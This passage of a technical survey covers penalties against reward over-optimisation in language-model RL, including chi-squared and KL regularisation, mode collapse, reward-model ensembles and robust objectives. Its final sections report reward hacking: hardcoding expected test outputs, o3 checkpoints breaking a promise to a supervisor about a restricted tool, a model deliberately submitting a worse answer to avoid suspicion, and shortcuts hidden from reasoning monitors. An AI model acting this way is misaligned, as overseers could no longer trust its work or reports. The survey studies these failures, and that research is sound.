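*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) introduces χPO, a version of DPO based on this idea. χPO replaces the log-ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips large differences between the two responses' terms. If true rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best KL-regularised policy can make a response about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the factor is at most on the order of $1+R/\beta$. For $R=3$ and $\beta=0.5$, these expressions equal about 403 and 7.

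With a pure chi-squared penalty at $\beta=0.5$, the best policy in the three-answer example gives C a probability of 0.06 and has a true value of 0.72. The best KL-regularised policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.20 and has a true value of 0.17. The chi-squared penalty protects less at smaller $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, its best policy gives C a probability of 0.22 and never writes A. A pure chi-squared penalty can produce probabilities of exactly zero, which breaks DPO's derivation, so χPO keeps a KL term as well.

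Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy whose responses the comparison data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs depends on that policy's average probability ratio. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy DPO could choose, and they give an example in which DPO fails for every value of $\beta$. The χPO guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy, and the ideal $\beta$ depends on quantities not known in advance.

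Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. For a correlation $c$, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the inequality above gives

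$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,2D_{\chi^2}}\right)$$

If the proxy gain is 2 and $2D_{\chi^2}=4$, the true gain is at least 0.54 when $c=0.5$ and at least 1.25 when $c=0.9$, so a better proxy (one with a higher $c$) needs a weaker penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. This matters when small changes in action lead to very different states. They tested this approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true goal was to reduce commuting time. Occupancy penalties gave better true reward in every environment, and the chi-squared version was usually less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version.

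Long responses make the method harder to use. The average probability ratio is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a policy with a KL of 10 has an average ratio of at least 22,000. The inequality then allows the average error to grow by 148 standard deviations, so it offers no practical protection. Estimates of the average ratio from a few samples are also very noisy. The guarantees are most informative when the policy stays much closer to the reference model than RLHF policies often do.

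### Training without a penalty

Many recipes for verifiable rewards set $\beta$ to zero. The argument for Dr. GRPO was that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports stable PPO training at several model sizes with a simple rule-based reward and no KL term in the reward or the loss.

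The penalty can also hold learning back. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that a KL term limited how much responses grew in length in Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests. In tests for another model, Skywork-OR1, the KL loss pulled the policy back almost to the reference model, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition stopped improving. But two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the KL loss and still reported large gains.

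With an accurate checker, the policy can still forget skills or lose fluency, so two of the three reasons for a penalty remain. Checkers also have loopholes. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the model sometimes earned its reward while leaving the reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the formatting tags.

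Training in that study easily collapsed without a KL term, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. The exact solution cannot explain this, because at that $\beta$ a reward of 1 outweighs any log-ratio below 10,000, so the best policy is practically the same as with no penalty. The penalty must instead have changed the course of training. One possible mechanism involves groups of answers that all receive the same reward. The reward produces no gradient for these groups, so their only gradient comes from the penalty, even when it is tiny.

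*Ring-Zero* (2026) found a similar need for the penalty in a model with a trillion parameters. Without it, the probabilities computed by the training and generation software drifted apart, the policy's output lost its variety, and the reward crashed. Adding the penalty prevented all three problems. This is evidence that the penalty stabilises training at that scale, but not that the policy should remain close to the original model.

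### Resetting the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty during long training runs because it preserved variety more reliably than DAPO's techniques or a higher sampling temperature. As training continues, however, the penalty can dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The paper proposes a *reference reset*, which replaces the frozen copy with a more recent version of the policy. This drops the KL to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

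A reset gives up the limit on total drift. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every period multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. After $m$ periods the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{m\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. This is the best policy for a single run with coefficient $\beta/m$. In the three-answer example, four periods at $\beta=2$ give the same policy as one at $\beta=0.5$. C's probability rises from 0.035 after the first period to 0.537 after the fourth, and true value falls from 0.43 to −0.69.

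Resetting the reference model lets the policy move further, which is usually what the developer wants when an accurate checker provides the reward. If the reward is learned, the developer needs to check quality again after each reset, because the reported KL no longer measures how far the policy has moved in total.

### Why correct answers become alike

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while making its correct answers more alike. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. One sign is that accuracy on a single attempt rises while pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, stalls or falls.

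Some of the narrowing comes from the policy gradient update itself. Suppose a wrong answer A has probability 0.6, and two correct answers, B and C, have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1. The gradient on each logit is proportional to the answer's probability, so B's logit at first rises three times as fast as C's. If the steps are very small, B is ten times as common as C by the time accuracy reaches 94%, and twenty times as common at 98.5%. In the limit, C disappears even though it earns the same reward as B.

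*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the expected-return objective and argues that a KL penalty counteracts the collapse without removing its cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome, which removes the advantage of common answers. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that learns to find paths through a network. They show that policy-gradient training can keep reducing the variety of the model's outputs even after training accuracy reaches 100%. A KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

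### When the target itself is narrow

A KL penalty does not remove the problem, because the policy it aims for may have little variety. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the exact solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, when $\beta$ is small, slight differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Second, when two answers have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same as in the reference model at every $\beta$. In the example above, the best policy therefore writes B three times as often as C. The penalty prevents B from replacing C entirely,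 but no value of $\beta$ makes C more common relative to B.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the policy can still collapse because some of those probabilities can be extremely small. At $\beta=0.001$, losing one point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{-1000}$, so in practice the policy will never sample it.

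GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that in reinforcement learning, the choice of KL penalty changes the target distribution, and either direction can produce a narrow one. The common view that reverse KL seeks a single mode while forward KL covers them all applies to fitting a fixed target. With a forward-KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\beta/(\lambda-r)$, so two answers with equal rewards again keep their ratio under the reference policy.

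Two answers are equally likely under $\pi^*$ when $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for both. The researchers' method, MARA, therefore raises the reward of good answers that have low probability under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, adding $0.1\log3\approx0.11$ to C's reward would make C as common as B. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

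### Forward-KL alternatives

Other researchers still report gains from methods based on forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues blame reverse KL for both forgetting and the fall in pass@$k$. Before training, their method finds the problems that the initial model almost always solves and stores correct answers to them. During training, it applies a forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence only to those problems and leaves the policy unconstrained on harder ones. With a forward KL, this amounts to training the model to keep imitating the stored answers.

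The method beat GRPO on both single-attempt accuracy and pass@$k$ in mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But besides reversing the direction of the divergence, it stores only correct answers and removes the penalty from hard problems, and either of these two additions could help by itself.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces DMPO, which gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the shares favour high rewards. DMPO adds a loss for the squared difference between these shares and the policy's weighting of the answers. Two equally good answers get equal targets even if the policy strongly favours one of them. This may explain more of the benefit than the connection with forward KL does. On optimisation puzzles with many valid solutions, DMPO reached 43.9% of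 the best known quality on average, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. It can only balance answers that appear in the group, so it does not help recover a strategy that the policy has stopped sampling.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can always prevent a policy from concentrating on one strategy. A strategy here is a set of responses that training reinforces or suppresses together. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$, the best policy uses it almost exclusively. With a KL penalty, a lead of $6.8\beta$ is enough to raise a strategy's share from 10% to 99%. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy under GRPO eventually collapsed with either penalty, as it did without one.

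### What a strong penalty costs

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the trade between variety and accuracy. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has problems with several correct solutions, and its checker identifies which solution a response used. This lets them measure variety as the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions.

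The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with Dr. GRPO at six values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared the KL penalty with a replay method, which stores one example of each correct solution found during training and rehearses all of them equally. The table shows two of the five tasks, with the KL penalty at its strongest.

| Task | Method | Pass@8 | Variety |
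|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |
| Planning with ingredients | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| Planning with ingredients | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |

On algebra, the penalty preserved slightly more variety than replay, but the model solved far fewer problems. The penalty does not explain the whole 0.609 gap in pass@8, because replay also improves on ordinary training. On the planning task, the penalty was better on both measures. The initial model's plans were already varied, with a score of 0.91, so staying close to that model preserved useful variety. On a graph-colouring task, no value of $\beta$ matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

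## Making the reward harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. Other methods are meant to improve the reward itself.

### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree about familiar responses and may make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble treats their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the plain mean of $k$ scores with two more cautious rules, the minimum and a mean with a penalty for variance:

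$$R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose three reward models score answers A, B and C from the earlier example, whose true values are 0, 1 and −2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Reward model 3 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
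| Minimum | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Two of the three models score C above B, and so does their mean, but the cautious rules give B the higher score. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the mean produces C 42% of the time and has a true value of −0.25. The best policy under either cautious rule almost never produces C and has a true value close to 1.

The cautious rules need a precaution because comparisons cannot determine the constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum is meaningless if the members' constants differ. If reward model 3 added 5 to its three scores, its rankings would not change, but it would never supply the minimum. C's lowest score would then be 1.5 and B's 0.8, so the minimum would favour C. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to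 the reward model's loss. The penalty is the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, and it keeps the scores centred near zero.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In one version, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between raters. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples did not over-optimise under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

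Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The ensemble's cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which significantly lowered performance.

An ensemble of five reward models has to keep all five in memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces memory use by giving one network three output layers. In its PPO experiment, a policy trained with this network reached a gold reward similar to that of one trained with three separate networks.

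### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

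Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. For the largest reward models, best-of-64 summaries chosen by a single model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a bigger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised the win rate to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%.

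Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and exposed mistakes that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. In the original preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

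A simple model shows why adding members does not help with these errors. Write each member's score as

$$r_i=r+b+e_i$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ an error that all members share, and $e_i$ an independent error. Averaging $k$ members divides the variance of the independent part by $k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. The variance penalty cannot detect $b$ either, since adding the same number to every score does not change their spread. If every member overrates lists by 1, then at $\beta=0.1$ the best policy makes the odds of a list about 22,000 times too high, whether the ensemble has two members or a hundred. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy for the biased mean reward.

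Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but are overconfident about responses far from the training data. Policy gradient training can push the model toward such responses.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

New comparisons can correct a shared error if raters see the responses that contain it. To measure how much a policy exploits its reward model, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained one reward model on each half of their data. They optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other. They attributed the gap to a shortage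 of comparisons between high-scoring responses.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a roughly weekly loop for making the reward harder to exploit. The researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

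The weekly models had more data and better settings than the earlier ones, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with 52-billion-parameter models. One run used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early models. The other used the same number, split equally among the early models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained in the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence that fresh labels help than Ziegler and colleagues' online–offline comparison, in which results varied widely between runs.

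Predicting which response people prefer gets harder as the policy improves. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between the early models' responses, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling and 67% on those from the weekly policies.

New labels also cannot supply information that the raters' instructions exclude. Bai and colleagues collected harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two responses. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have taught the policies a better answer, so the researchers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

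*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Llama 2's developers also worked in roughly weekly rounds. They began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept these in the training data throughout. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

### How much repeated labelling could add

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. With one reward model, a policy at distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from its starting point has gained $d\,(a-b\log d)$ in gold reward. Now divide the same distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each. The total gain is

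$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a-b\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

The extra term, $b\,d\log k$, comes from restarting the logarithm in every round. With the earlier illustrative coefficients, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, a policy that reaches a KL of 16 gains 1.29 in total over one round, 1.85 over two and 2.40 over four. The peak is also $k$ times as high and occurs at $k$ times the distance.

The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful because Bai's reward model became less accurate as the responses improved. If $b$ rises from round to round, the policy gains less than the formula predicts.

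The formula must also fail when the rounds are very short, since it predicts an unlimited gain as $k$ grows. If gold scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at a KL of 16 can gain more than $\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$, but the formula predicts a larger gain after about 230 rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when rounds are shorter than some minimum distance, which they did not measure. They also note that repeated labelling leaves $a$ unchanged, so the relabelling does not recover the reward lost to ordinary noise in the scores.

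### Planning for a wrong reward

A robust objective is designed to work across a range of possible errors in the reward model. The standard one, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), chooses the policy with the best value under the worst plausible reward. Wang and colleagues, whose paper on Wasserstein robustness also criticises KL penalties, argue that this is too pessimistic. Their method, DRRO (the extra R is for regret), instead minimises the worst plausible regret, which is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward.

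For one prompt, suppose the errors in all the scores add up to at most $\delta$ in absolute size. DRO then maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

because the worst case takes the whole error off the most probable response. DRRO maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\max_i\,(r_i-\delta\pi_i)$$

The second term is large when a response has a high score but the policy rarely generates it. In that case, the worst error is one where the score understates how good the response is.

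The table applies both objectives to the three-answer example, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and $\delta=5$, the actual size of the error in C's score. The last column assumes instead that C's true value is 2, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

| Objective | A | B | C | True value | True value if C is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
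| DRO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| DRRO | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | −1.07 | 1.60 |

DRO does not use the ranking and spreads its probability evenly. If C's true value were 8, which is also within the error budget, DRO's policy would fall 5 points short of the best one, while DRRO's can fall at most 2.4 points short. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO does at least as well as DRO when the reward model ranks the responses correctly. When the highest-scoring response is actually the worst, as in the original example, DRRO can do worse because it relies on the ranking.

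In practice, DRRO adds a bonus to the GRPO rewards of sampled responses that have a high score but a low probability. The bonus for a response shrinks as its probability rises. The error budget grows with the KL from the reference model, and the training objective has no KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on conversation prompts and evaluated it with a separate reward model. The table shows the highest improvement in gold reward during training, averaged over five seeds.

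| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised mean | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33 |

DRRO reached the highest peak gold reward, but with every method gold reward could still fall once the policy drifted too far. Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, contrary to the earlier ensemble results, so the benefit of an ensemble depends on the setting. The policy was also very small. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial error budget and tune the method, so a developer would need a judge more reliable than the reward model being optimised.

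### Training on discovered failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors before a policy can exploit them. It looks for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each position, it considers only the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The response should remain good because every token is one the policy was likely to write. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

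REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best. It keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the other response in the original pair. REFORM then adds the corrected pairs to the training data and trains a new reward model on the enlarged set. For Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the added pairs increased the number of comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790.

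Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. The new reward models lost less accuracy on average, although they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. When PPO used the new reward model, Gemini judged the resulting policy less harmful.

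The method depends on the starting policy to label each response as good or bad, and that policy can be wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to check the examples. They also acknowledge that a search through text cannot find every failure. Training may lead a policy to errors that the search missed. The PPO runs also stopped early, so they do not show how well the new reward model works under heavy optimisation.

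### Do verifiable rewards end the problem?

A checker that compares an answer with a known solution has no learned bias toward length or flattery. But it usually tests something narrower than what the developer wants. For example, the developer may want code that works on every input, while the checker runs only a few tests.

Suppose a policy solves a hard programming task properly in 2% of attempts, and in another 5% passes the tests by writing their expected outputs into the code. Both responses receive a reward of 1, and everything else receives 0. The policy gradient multiplies the same advantage by each response's probability, so it reinforces the shortcut 2.5 times as strongly as the proper solution. Even a perfectly reliable checker would train this policy to cheat, because both responses pass the tests.

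Models can also learn about graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from *reward hacking*, which is using a flaw in the grading to get a high score. A model can hack a test out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

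Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's intentions when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on invented articles and textbooks to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader. Putting the same claims in a prompt might not work, because a model could disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

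Researchers tested early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
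|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded and usually broke it otherwise. The model's preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to increase during training across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend varied between evaluations. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

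Tests on models with known habits support the method. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average difference on a coding-style choice from 33 to 86 points. The o3 results, however, come from intermediate checkpoints without safety training, so they do not measure how often the released model behaves this way.

### How often do models game their graders?

How often a model targets the grader depends heavily on the situation. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at it in 39–42%. One late checkpoint answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number alongside stray data showing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

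Rates in ordinary training can be much lower. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness does not necessarily lead to cheating, but according to Anthropic's card for the newer Fable 5, that model increasingly tracks whether it could exploit its surroundings to gain reward, which can change its behavior.

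A low rate of visible cheating may also be misleading. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* notes that visible misbehaviour is declining in frontier models and asks whether this means they are becoming aligned.

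### A penalty for cheating is also a proxy

A developer can add a penalty for cheating to the reward, but this requires a way to detect cheating, and the policy can learn to avoid detection. For example, if the penalty applies only when the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the policy can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

A model can avoid a penalty on reasoning that mentions a shortcut by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, a penalty of $c$ raises the odds of an unstated shortcut relative to a stated one by a factor of $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 20 when $c=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$. The odds of an unstated shortcut relative to honest work do not change, because the penalty applies to neither.

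Leaving the written reasoning out of the penalty removes this incentive to hide shortcuts. The reasoning is still an incomplete record, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against misbehaviour may teach a model only what earns reward in particular settings. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.
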